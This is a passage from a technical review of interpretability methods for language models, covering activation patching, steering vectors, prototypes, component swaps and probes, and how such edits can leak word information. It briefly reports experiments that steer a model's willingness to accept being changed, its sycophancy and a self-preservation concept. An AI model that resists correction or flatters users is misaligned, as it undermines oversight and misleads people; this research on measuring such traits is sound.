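Repeating an edit at different layers helps show where its result is easiest to misread. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patches between two prompts that begin "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", and both continue "the student will be seen by the". The patch is effective at the subject ("linguist" or "actor") in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Besides the usual doubts about the first and last layers, even a success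 in the middle layers could be a copied word, because the word to insert is also the word to predict.

### Raising the score of the concept's name

The residual stream gives every edit a direct route to the output. Leaving out the final normalisation, the logit of token t is the inner product of the last activation with a fixed vector u_t, one of the network's output weights. If the researcher adds αd at an earlier layer and no later layer cancels it, it contributes

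change in logit(t) = α (u_t · d)

even if no later layer responds to it at all. A direction estimated from texts about cats is likely to have a positive product with the output vector for "cat", so enough of it will produce the word, just as turning up one of Ahmad and colleagues' units raises the score of "true".

The common measure of steering success cannot detect this problem because it counts a bare mention of the concept as a success. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers estimate a concept's probability from how often the concept appears in sampled text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds, across 24 families of two-valued concepts, that a concept's alignment with the output weights predicts how well steering works. Steering had no effect on concepts that the network represented without such alignment. A researcher who keeps only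 the directions that steer well may therefore select directions that make particular words more likely and discard others that the network uses internally.

Word counts and steering quality can also diverge. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derived directions from stories that illustrate opposite concepts, picked the 20 words most typical of each concept's stories, and counted those words in Qwen3-8B's steered output.

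| Steering strength | Share of typical words | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

Doubling the strength from 0.25 to 0.5 produced many more of the typical words but barely changed the score, and across concepts the two measures correlated at only 0.36. But the directions do not seem to depend heavily on these words. When the experimenters replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side for self-preservation and recomputed the direction, its cosine similarity to the original was 0.96, compared with 0.99 when they replaced 60 other words.

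Output-side leakage is a particular problem when the experiment asks the model about its own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injected concept vectors into Claude models and checked whether the models reported noticing them. Injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers in Opus 4.1, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the reports. But the model did mention the concept more often as the injection grew stronger, so naming the concept correctly is weaker evidence that the model noticed it.

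*Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by switching the edit off before the model starts to answer. The injected vector can then affect the answer's logits only if attention retrieves information from the earlier, edited positions. That information could still include the concept's name, so a correct name doesn't show whether the model retrieved the concept or only the word.

### Answers that depend on the concept without naming it

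A better test, the derived-answer test, uses a question whose answer differs from the word that names the concept. Suppose the researcher writes "France" into the activations and the prompt asks for a capital. An edit that only raises the score of "France" will produce "France", while a network that uses the inserted concept should answer "Paris". The country example comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), in which an active representation of France lets the model recall the capital, the currency or the continent. The results of swapping such concepts belong in the discussion of component swaps.

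The answer "Paris" is not quite convincing on its own, because a direction that raises the score of "France" may also raise the scores of related words. It helps to ask several questions with the same edit. The answer should become "Paris" for the question about the capital and "euro" for the question about the currency. If the score of "Paris" rises just as much on the currency question, the edit is probably promoting words related to France.

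David and Fomin extended this by changing which answer was correct. In Gemma-31B, inserting a day into the prompt with the scrambled order always produced that day's successor in the scrambled order, while the same substitution in a prompt with the normal order always produced the normal successor. In each case, the successor from the other order appeared only at about the chance rate of 0.14. A fixed association between Wednesday and Thursday cannot explain both results. A random vector of the same length also did no better than chance, so the effect did not come from merely disturbing the activations.

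David and Fomin conclude that the model computes the successor from the inserted day and the order in the prompt. But they took the donor activation from a prompt with the same order, so it may already have contained the successor. Inserting a donor activation from the normal-order prompt into the scrambled one would test this. If their conclusion is right, the answer should still follow the scrambled order.

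Asking for a derived answer also doesn't rule out that the patch merely swapped the input word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies how models prepare a rhyme, using the opening line of a couplet. When that line ended in "bliss", patching in the activation of "joy" at layer 1 made the model end the next line with "toy". Patching in "pain" in place of "grief" at layer 2 gave a line ending in "rain". Both answers depend on the inserted word without naming it, but changing the word in the prompt would have the same effect. The rhyme depends on the word's sound, so the successful patch gives no evidence about joy as a concept. A derived-answer test needs a layer at which the patch no longer amounts to a word swap.

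### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy concepts

Donors that express the concept in different words reduce the leakage at its source. If "automobile" works as well as "car", the spelling of "car" cannot be responsible for the effect. Donors in another language usually share even less of the word's form, and a prototype can be averaged over several languages for the same reason. The method assumes that the network separates a word's meaning from its form somewhere. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports attention heads that do so to a useful extent.

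They looked for heads that copy earlier text. To find token-copying heads, they patched each head's output between prompts containing random tokens and measured whether this raised the probability of the next token to be copied. To find concept-copying heads, they patched at the position before a multi-token word and measured the probability of the word's second token. A head that copies one token at a time should have little effect on that second token. The two rankings of heads barely overlapped.

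In Llama-2-7B, replacing the outputs of the concept heads with their averages made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. Doing the same to the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense tokens, but it could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either change, since either group of heads can copy them. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. These results are close to the double dissociation that neuroscientists look for, although they were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

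Feucht, Todd and colleagues used translation to test whether a gain-of-function edit transfers a concept or only a word. The donor prompt asked the model to translate a Spanish word into Italian, and the recipient prompt asked it to translate a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. When they copied the concept heads' outputs from the donor to the recipient, the model gave the donor's word in Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", for example, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". This is neither the donor's Spanish word nor its Italian translation, so neither form of token leakage can easily explain it. The effect was strongest with the top 80 heads. Patching a different set of heads, which promote the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, changed the output language but not the concept.

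Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used these heads to separate the contents of ordinary activations. Each head has a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and their product OV determines what the head extracts from an activation and writes to the stream. Summing these products over the top 80 concept heads gives a single matrix:

L = Σ O_h V_h

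The test used analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China", where the nearest neighbour among the words in the task should be "Beijing". Such analogies succeeded 47% of the time with the raw activations of Llama-2-7B and 80% of the time after multiplying by L. The matching matrix from the token heads worked better for spelling changes, as in "coding − code + dance = dancing". Keeping only the 256 strongest of L's 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy, so the information lies in a small part of the activation. This small part is a candidate for component swaps, but Feucht, Wallace and Bau compared vectors outside the network and did not write the results back in.

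Their results for plural nouns apply to the example of "key" and "keys". The arithmetic worked with both the concept heads and the token heads, and in the token heads forming a plural can amount to adding an "s". An edit from "key" to "keys" could therefore change the verb through the meaning "more than one" or the form of the word. Irregular plurals and nouns whose singular and plural are the same, such as "sheep", would help separate the two.

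## Using a class average as the replacement

An activation taken from a single noun carries that noun's spelling and meaning into an edit, whether its plural is regular or not. To weaken that influence, a researcher can average the activations at "keys", "children", "sheep" and many other plural nouns. This average, called a prototype, represents the whole class. No one word contributes much to it, so it is less likely than a single donor's activation to work by inserting a particular word.

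### What cancels and what stays

Write the activation of example i as s + r_i, where s is what all the examples share and r_i is what is peculiar to this one. The average over n examples is

h_mean = s + (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

If the peculiarities vary independently around zero, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 examples leave about a tenth of what a single example would carry. The shared part s does not shrink. It includes plural number and anything else the examples have in common, so if they all come from short English statements, the prototype carries that property too. Residual-stream activations also share a large offset regardless of the input. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) subtracts this offset before comparing activations.

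### Overwriting and adding

In the toy example, suppose the plural nouns include as many living beings as things, and their contexts average to zero. The plural prototype is then (+1, 0, 0), and the singular prototype, built from a similar mix, is (−1, 0, 0). Subtracting the singular prototype from the plural one gives the mean difference, (2, 0, 0). The last two columns again give the logit difference in the two imaginary networks.

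| Edit to "key" | Number | Animacy | Context | Network using number | Network using animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Overwrite with the plural prototype | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Add the plural prototype | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Add the balanced mean difference | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | +2 | −2 |
| Add an unbalanced mean difference | +1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +2 | +0.4 |

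Overwriting sets the correct grammatical number but erases the recipient's own word and context. In the network that uses animacy, this moves the logit difference from −2 to 0, which could be mistaken for a partial success, but the change comes only from deleting animacy. Adding the prototype keeps the recipient's information but moves number only halfway from singular to plural, because the prototype represents a plural noun rather than the change between the two. The balanced mean difference represents that change, so adding it gives exactly the intended result.

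In the last row, 80% of the plural examples are animals and 80% of the singular ones are objects. The average animacy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for the plurals and −0.6 for the singulars, so the mean difference is (2, 1.2, 0). After this edit, the network that uses animacy gives "are" the higher score, even though it doesn't use number. A larger sample with the same proportions would only estimate the 1.2 more precisely. A weaker edit wouldn't help either, because scaling the vector scales both coordinates, so the leakage stays at 60% of the intended change.

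If the researcher has labels for animacy, they can compute the difference separately for animals and for objects and average the two with equal weight, which gives (2, 0, 0) again. Minimal pairs do the same without labels, because subtracting "dog" from "dogs" and "key" from "keys" cancels animacy within each pair, whatever the proportion of animals to objects. But neither method removes something that accompanies the concept in every example, such as the final "s" of regular plurals. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrasting prompts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing among the common differences between the two sets.

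Adding a fixed vector also makes the same change wherever the recipient starts. If the recipient is already "keys", adding (2, 0, 0) moves its number coordinate to +3, further than any noun in the example. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection to steering in general, arguing that the outcome at a given strength varies between prompts because it depends on how much of the behaviour the model already shows.

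### A concept averaged over languages

Averaging over languages dilutes spelling more thoroughly than averaging over words in one language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) averaged over languages to test whether Llama 2 7B represents concepts independently of language. They reasoned that if the model ties each concept to a language, an average over several languages should be an incoherent mixture that the model cannot translate.

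The recipient prompt gave five example translations from French to Chinese, followed by a French word to translate, such as the word for "lemon". The donor prompts asked for translations of another concept, such as "book", in five other language combinations, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. Dumas and colleagues averaged the donors' activations at the last token of the word to translate. They then replaced the recipient's activation at the corresponding position with this average, at every layer from a chosen one to the last. They edited all the later layers because the final position of the prompt appears to collect the concept over several of them.

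Across 200 pairs of prompts, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book" when the overwriting began at any layer from 0 to 15. The average worked better than an activation from a single German-to-Italian prompt, as it did in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. Averaging over five different German-to-Italian prompts did not help. The gain therefore depended on the variety of languages, not the number of activations.

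If an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

z_concept + (z_German + z_Dutch + z_Chinese + z_Spanish + z_Russian) / 5

Averaging reduces each language's share of the activation to a fifth, but does not remove it. It also dilutes the ambiguities of individual words. For example, the German "Strauß" can mean an ostrich or a bouquet, but the other four words for "ostrich" do not share this double meaning. The average keeps whatever the donors have in common, including the format of a translation prompt. This is harmless here because the recipient has the same format, which may explain why overwriting the activation completely does so little damage.

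The evidence for a language-independent concept is incomplete. Chinese was both the language of the answer and one of the donors' input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. The German-to-Italian donor did not include that word. Separate circuits for each language might also benefit from the average, if each responded to its own fifth of the mixture and they all favoured the same Chinese word. Dumas and colleagues expected such circuits to interfere with each other, but they did not test how a language-specific circuit responds to a diluted input.

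Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other languages and also ran a test that avoids the overlap with the answer. They wrote the averaged activation into a prompt that asked for a definition, then scored the model's text by its similarity to definitions in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. For definitions in English and French, no donor prompt used the language of the definition. The definitions scored as well as or better than those the model wrote when it saw the word normally, and averaging over languages improved them slightly. A definition is better evidence than a translated word because it is a derived answer. The test covered only simple, drawable concepts such as "ant", and Dumas and colleagues leave open how the model represents words specific to one language.

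The concept-copying heads of Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later allowed a similar transfer without averaging over languages.

### Steering vectors from one pair and from many

Steering usually adds a difference between activations, and the simplest version uses one pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) pads the two prompts to the same length, runs the network on both, and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. It multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the activations of a new prompt. With only one pair, incidental differences between the prompts don't average out. In the toy example, "dogs" minus "key" is (2, 2, −1), and adding that to "key" with a coefficient of 1 reproduces "dogs" exactly, so the edit is equivalent to patching from a single donor.

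Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that vectors from a single pair did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. They averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations at these two letters, the steering vector is

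v = average over pairs of (h⁺ − h⁻)

They added v at every position after the user's prompt. On 50 new questions about whether the model would accept being changed, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the accepting answers an average probability of 0.57 without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a much smaller effect. The probability of a sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting it.

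### When the answer letter becomes part of the vector

Using the same question twice cancels the question, but the two prompts still end in different letters. Suppose the answer that shows the behaviour is A in a share p of the pairs and B in the rest. If c is the behaviour's contribution to the difference, the average is

v = c + (2p − 1)(h_A − h_B)

where h_A and h_B are the contributions of the two letters. At p = 0.5 the letters cancel. At p = 0.8 the vector retains 0.6 of the difference between them, the same fraction as for animacy in the unbalanced toy example.

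Panickssery and colleagues knew that the letters affected the activations. When they projected the activations onto two dimensions, the examples always separated by letter. From about a third of the way through the layers, the examples also separated by behaviour, which they took as a good sign. This shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but not that the average no longer contains information about the letter.

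Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. While they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, and measured whether each vector favoured the old letter or the old meaning. The figures are changes in log-likelihood, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

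| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Change towards the original letter | Change towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

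In the last two rows, no letter keeps its meaning, and the vector pushes the models slightly away from the label it was supposed to promote. A researcher who tested only the original assignment would have seen a large, apparently successful effect. The problem arose even though Gao and colleagues took the activations just before the answer, when the text did not yet contain an answer letter. The activation at that point can already prepare the model's choice of letter.

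The leaked information is also more general than a particular token. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, a vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3, even if they reordered the rows. They then looked for the directions that most affect the model's preference between the option labels. The vector's component along these directions accounts for only 15.4% of the squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect on the original letter.

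On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors followed the letter in aggregate, though not in Qwen2.5-7B. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, okay or good, they followed the meaning. The task may be the reason, but Gao and colleagues also used middle layers for this dataset and later layers for the other two. When they tested different layers on NormBank, the preference for the original letter appeared mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer could explain at least part of the difference.

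Based on the formula for v, balancing the letters while building the vector should cancel much of this. Reassigning the letters during the test then checks whether it did.

### How researchers choose the strength

Adding a mean difference at strength α = 1 shifts an activation by exactly the distance between the two class averages, but researchers usually choose the strength by its effect. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tunes the coefficient and the layer together. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1, and kept the multipliers small in open-ended tests because large ones made the text worse. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) selects the layer and strength that make the desired answer most probable on a validation set. With these settings, its method beat adding a mean difference by 9 to 11 percentage points on three behaviours.

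Searching for a strength that works is reasonable if the aim is to control the model, but it weakens the evidence if the aim is to learn what a direction represents. With the unbalanced difference (2, 1.2, 0), the number of "key" after an edit of strength α is −1 + 2α, and its animacy is −1 + 1.2α. The network that uses number switches to "are" once α passes 0.5, and the network that uses animacy switches once α passes 0.83, so the search will succeed in both. Fixing the strength in advance avoids selecting for success. Reporting results over a range of strengths, as *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) does, at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the strength. But both networks here would also pass at α = 1, so only a better-balanced vector or a test that varies animacy separately would tell them apart.

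### Inputs and models that do not respond

A vector's average effect can hide large differences between inputs. According to Gao and colleagues, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* showed that steering vectors are sensitive to the input, rely on spurious cues and perform poorly outside the original setting. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering off Course* that the same paper also found some concepts that could not be steered at all.

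Da Silva and colleagues asked whether steering methods carry over to new models. They tested 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as giving antonyms, past tenses and capitals. Two of their methods try to make a model perform a task without seeing any examples of it:

- A function vector sums the average outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts that demonstrate the task. The researcher adds it to the activation of a prompt without examples.
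- A task vector is the activation from one prompt with five examples. The researcher writes it over the activation of the new prompt.

In the toy example's terms, a function vector is a prototype that the researcher adds without subtracting the average for another task. The right strength is uncertain because the sum of a few heads' outputs may be much shorter than the activation it is added to. Da Silva and colleagues therefore tried strengths from 0.5 to 64, from 2 to 1,024 heads, and every layer, but many models showed no improvement and some performed worse. For example, function vectors had worked in Llama 2 7B but were unreliable in Mistral 7B v0.3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

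Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on false assumptions about how far internal mechanisms generalise across models. Using function vectors, for example, means assuming that a few attention heads carry the representation of the task. When an edit fails, the model may still represent the task, but in more places than the edit reaches. The failure does mean, though, that success in one model is weak evidence about another.

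Steering also differs from prompting in how it treats individual tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe a prompt's effect as a set of changes to activations and find that these changes are strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. Adding one vector at the same strength to every token does not reproduce this variation. They got better results with a model that estimates a separate strength for each token from its activation.

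### Why one position may not reproduce a persona

Some instructions affect so many positions that no replacement at a single position can stand in for them. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as "As a senior software engineer, review this design". For each combination, Xu compared the activations from four prompts, with and without the persona and with and without the task. If h_0 is the activation with neither, the prediction for both together is

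h_predicted = h_0 + Δ_persona + Δ_task

where each Δ is the change caused by adding that part alone. These differences come from single prompts, but they face the same question as a mean difference: does adding the vector reproduce the concept's effect?

Xu first substituted the prediction into the full prompt, which still contained the persona, and measured KL divergence. This is 0 when the model's next-token probabilities match those of the unedited prompt and rises as they diverge. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, substituting at the last prompt position in layer 14 gave a median of 0.229 over 48 combinations of long personas and tasks. At the first two generated tokens, the median was 0.056. The two changes therefore add up reasonably well at these positions.

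The result was very different when Xu removed the persona from the prompt, leaving "As a thoughtful person" and the task, and tried to supply the persona through the activation. The results are medians over 24 combinations.

| Replacement at the last prompt position | KL divergence from the real persona prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Predicted activation, layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Actual activation from the persona prompt, layer 14 | 2.64 |
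| Predicted activations, layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Predicted activations, seven layers from 10 to 22 | 3.04 |

Even the actual activation closed only about 13% of the gap, so a more accurate vector could not have solved the problem. Xu attributes this to the model continuing to attend to the words of the persona description as it writes. An edit at the last position cannot supply the information the model would have taken from those words. Editing more layers at the same position doesn't help either, and holding the activation fixed at many layers may prevent the normal computation between them.

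A test of the generated text supports this explanation. Xu checked 80-token continuations for words typical of each persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer. At least one such word appeared in 16 of 24 texts from the unedited prompt, 14 after substituting the prediction, 15 after subtracting the persona's contribution at the same position, and 1 after removing the persona from the prompt. Since subtraction and substitution gave almost the same result, the typical words probably came from the persona description still in the prompt. The 14 is therefore weak evidence that the prediction preserves the persona, though Xu takes it as confirmation. A stronger test would write activations into many positions of a prompt without the persona, but Xu did not identify an edit of this kind that works.

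### An average or a real example

An average may be an activation that the network never produces. In the toy example, every noun has an animacy of −1 or +1, but the balanced prototype has an animacy of 0. The prototype is also shorter. It has a length of 1, while a plural noun with a context of ±0.5 has a length of 1.5, because the coordinates that differ between examples cancel in the average. A later section discusses how much this distance from natural activations matters. Adding a mean difference can avoid it, since the balanced edit in the table gives exactly the activation that "keys" would have.

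Rumbelow avoids averages when dividing activations into groups. Her method, Exemplar Partitioning, represents each group by a real activation, called an exemplar. It processes activations one at a time, adding each to an existing group if it is close enough to that group's exemplar and otherwise making it the exemplar of a new group. Rumbelow found that groups often drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the data when she used running averages instead of fixed exemplars. Researchers can also look up the text that produced an exemplar.

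The average is still better at recognising a concept. Rumbelow stored both representatives for each group and tested how well they detected 500 concepts in text. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Number of groups | Group average | Exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
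| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The exemplar is the first activation in its group, so it carries information about its own word and context, as a single donor does. Changing the order of the data produces different exemplars. The averages are fairly stable only for large, tight groups. When Rumbelow shuffled the data and matched up the groups, the averages of the most stable fifth had a mean cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, against 0.59 to 0.62 for the least stable fifth. These detection scores do not show which representative would make the better replacement, since a vector can detect a concept well and still carry other information into an edit.

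Grouping by similarity also tends to bring out the strongest feature of an activation. Rumbelow gives the example of a grammatical role that always occurs with a stronger feature for the word itself. Finer groups may then separate the roles within each word, but they never collect one role across all words. If grammatical number behaves the same way, "key" and "keys" may end up in neighbouring groups, and "dog" and "dogs" elsewhere. The researcher would still need labels to find the plural groups, and each exemplar would still encode its particular word.

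## Swapping only the part of the activation that carries the concept

An exemplar brings its own word into an edit for the same reason that any single donor does: the edit copies the whole activation. A researcher who knows which directions represent the concept can copy only the part of the donor's activation that lies along them and keep the rest of the recipient's. This is a component swap:

ĥ = h_recipient + P(h_donor − h_recipient)

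P is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector along the chosen directions and removes everything else. If P keeps everything, the formula reduces to activation patching. With a single direction v of length one, the edit replaces the recipient's value along v with the donor's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In the toy example, "dogs" minus "key" is (2, 2, −1). Its inner product with the true number axis, (1, 0, 0), is 2, so the edit gives (1, −1, 0.5). This is the vector the test requires, even though the donor is a different noun in a different sentence. Suppose instead that the researcher's estimate of the axis is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The inner product becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, and the edit adds 2.8 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (2.24, 1.68, 0). The number coordinate overshoots, and the animacy coordinate moves most of the way from thing to living being. The last two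 columns give the logit difference in the two imaginary networks, which is −2 in both before the edit.

| Direction | Donor | Edited "key" | Network using number | Network using animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | "dogs", another sentence | (1, −1, 0.5) | +2 | −2 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | "dogs", another sentence | (1.24, 0.68, 0.5) | +2.48 | +1.36 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | "keys", same sentence | (0.28, −0.04, 0.5) | +0.56 | −0.08 |

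This error is easy to make, because scaling the unbalanced mean difference from the previous section, (2, 1.2, 0), to length one gives (0.86, 0.51, 0), which is close to the faulty direction here. The last row shows that a poor direction can give a bad result even with a good donor. Patching the whole activation from "keys" would have produced the intended vector, but the swap changes number too little and also changes animacy. Component swaps are therefore most useful when no close minimal pair exists.

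Swaps also avoid overshooting when the recipient is already plural. Adding a mean difference would push the recipient's number coordinate past +1, but a swap along the true axis with a plural donor leaves it at +1.

### Learning the directions from the answers they should produce

Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds the directions by training. The researcher starts with an algorithm the network might follow, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb". For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies a counterfactual label, its answer when the number variable takes the donor's value and everything else in the recipient stays the same. For the recipient "key" and any plural donor, the label is "are".

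In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, with a linear map, the edit is

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D) W h_recipient + D W h_donor]

The matrix W converts the activation to new coordinates, and W⁻¹ converts it back. I is the identity matrix. D is a diagonal matrix with a one for each new coordinate that the researcher assigns to the concept and a zero for each of the others. The edit takes the concept's coordinates from the donor and the rest from the recipient. Multiplying out gives the general formula with P = W⁻¹DW. Swapping individual neurons is the special case W = I.

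Training keeps the network's own weights fixed and adjusts W to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c_k | x_k, ĥ_k)

where N is the number of training pairs, x_k is the recipient input of pair k, ĥ_k is its edited activation, and c_k is the counterfactual label. The loss is low when the edited network gives the labels a high probability. The researcher then applies the edit to new pairs and counts how often the network's answer matches the label. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

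The method can use the network's own behaviour to find a concept spread over many neurons. But it chooses the direction by how well the swap works, just as a search for the best steering strength chooses the strength that works best. Suppose every training pair combines "key" and "dogs". In the network that uses animacy, training can settle on the direction (0, 1, 0) and reach perfect accuracy, although this direction has nothing to do with number. Using "keys" as a donor for "dog" exposes the mistake. The label is "are", but the swap makes the subject inanimate, so the network outputs "is".

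### How much freedom the map should have

Balanced pairs do not help if W is too flexible. The original method restricts W to rotations, which makes P an ordinary projection, but Grant and colleagues allow any invertible matrix. In the toy example, W could map (number, animacy, context) to (number, animacy − number, context). If we swap only the first new coordinate, with "key" as recipient and "keys" as donor, number rises from −1 to +1. The swap leaves the second coordinate at 0, so animacy rises to +1 as well, and the edited activation is (1, 1, 0.5).

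The network that uses animacy now answers "are". With this map, it gives the expected verb for every pair of nouns that differ in number, so it appears to use number perfectly. But the map reads number from the donor and writes animacy into the recipient. A rotation reads and writes along the same directions, and in this example it could raise animacy no higher than 0.

Non-linear maps are even more flexible. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that a powerful enough non-linear map can, under certain assumptions, align any algorithm with a network. As Grant and colleagues point out, this makes it unclear what success with such a map reveals about the network. Like a lookup table, the map can treat "plural" differently for each noun, so it can translate the combination of "plural" and "key" into any activation that makes the network answer "are". The researcher would then be attributing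 to the network a computation that the map performs.

The usual reply is to limit the map, and Grant and colleagues consider only linear ones. However, a linear search will miss a concept that the network represents non-linearly. The toy map shows that requiring linearity is also not enough. Testing on new nouns would expose a lookup table, but not a linear map that converts number into animacy, because such a map works for every noun.

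If the edits match the proposed algorithm much more often than the unedited network does, the map is probably contributing part of the computation. For example, the algorithm would choose "are" after "keys" and "is" after "dog", but the unedited network that uses animacy gets both wrong. Even a rotation can find a direction that affects the output only through a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, which is a problem for the discussion of unnatural activations.

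### Moving an activation across a classifier's boundary

A classifier can take the place of the donor. The researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the activations of singular and plural nouns. This yields a direction w and a boundary between the two classes. AlterRep, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves an activation to a chosen side of such a boundary. For one probe, with w scaled to length one, the boundary at zero and plural on the positive side, the edit is

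ĥ = h − (w · h)w + α|w · h|w

The subtraction removes the recipient's component along w, and the last term adds a new one on the plural side. At α = 1, a singular noun moves to the same distance on the other side of the boundary, and a plural noun stays where it is. The full method trains several probes in turn, each on what remains after removing the earlier directions, because one probe rarely captures everything that distinguishes the classes.

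If most of the plural examples were animals, the probe might learn w = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its score for "key" is then −1.4, and the edit gives (1.24, 0.68, 0.5). The swap with "dogs" gave the same vector, because "dogs" scores +1.4. Editing without a donor therefore does not reduce leakage that comes from the direction.

Another kind of edit follows the probe's gradient. It changes the activation in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the probe's error for the desired class, until the probe's classification changes. This also works for a non-linear probe, which has no single direction. The result depends on where the researcher stops. For example, a step of 1.5 along w turns "key" into (0.2, −0.1, 0.5), which the probe classifies as plural, though the value for number has moved only 60% of the way from −1 to +1.

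Probe training doesn't use the network's answers, so the probe learns whatever separates the examples, including information that later layers ignore. A failed edit could mean that the network doesn't use the concept, or that it reads the concept along a different direction. Distributed alignment search avoids this ambiguity by training on the answers, but this also makes it more likely to find a direction that works for the wrong reason.

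### Exchanging one word's direction for another's

The network's own processing can supply the directions too, without a hypothesis about a particular task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how small changes in one vector affect another. For a given layer, they compute how a small change in the activation affects the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

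J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The lens vector for token t is v_t = Jᵀu_t, where u_t contains the token's output weights. This is roughly the direction that, on average, most increases the network's tendency to produce the token now or later. Averaging over prompts is important because the effect on a single prompt would also reflect how the network uses the concept in that prompt.

To replace concept s with concept t, place their lens vectors side by side in a matrix V. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ converts the activation into two coordinates, one per vector:

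c = V⁺h

ĥ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ exchanges the two entries of c. The edit leaves the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged. If the entries are c_s and c_t, the change simplifies to

ĥ − h = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap therefore steers along the difference between two lens vectors, without a donor, and the activation determines the strength. When the activation contains little of either concept, the two coordinates are nearly equal, so the edit changes very little.

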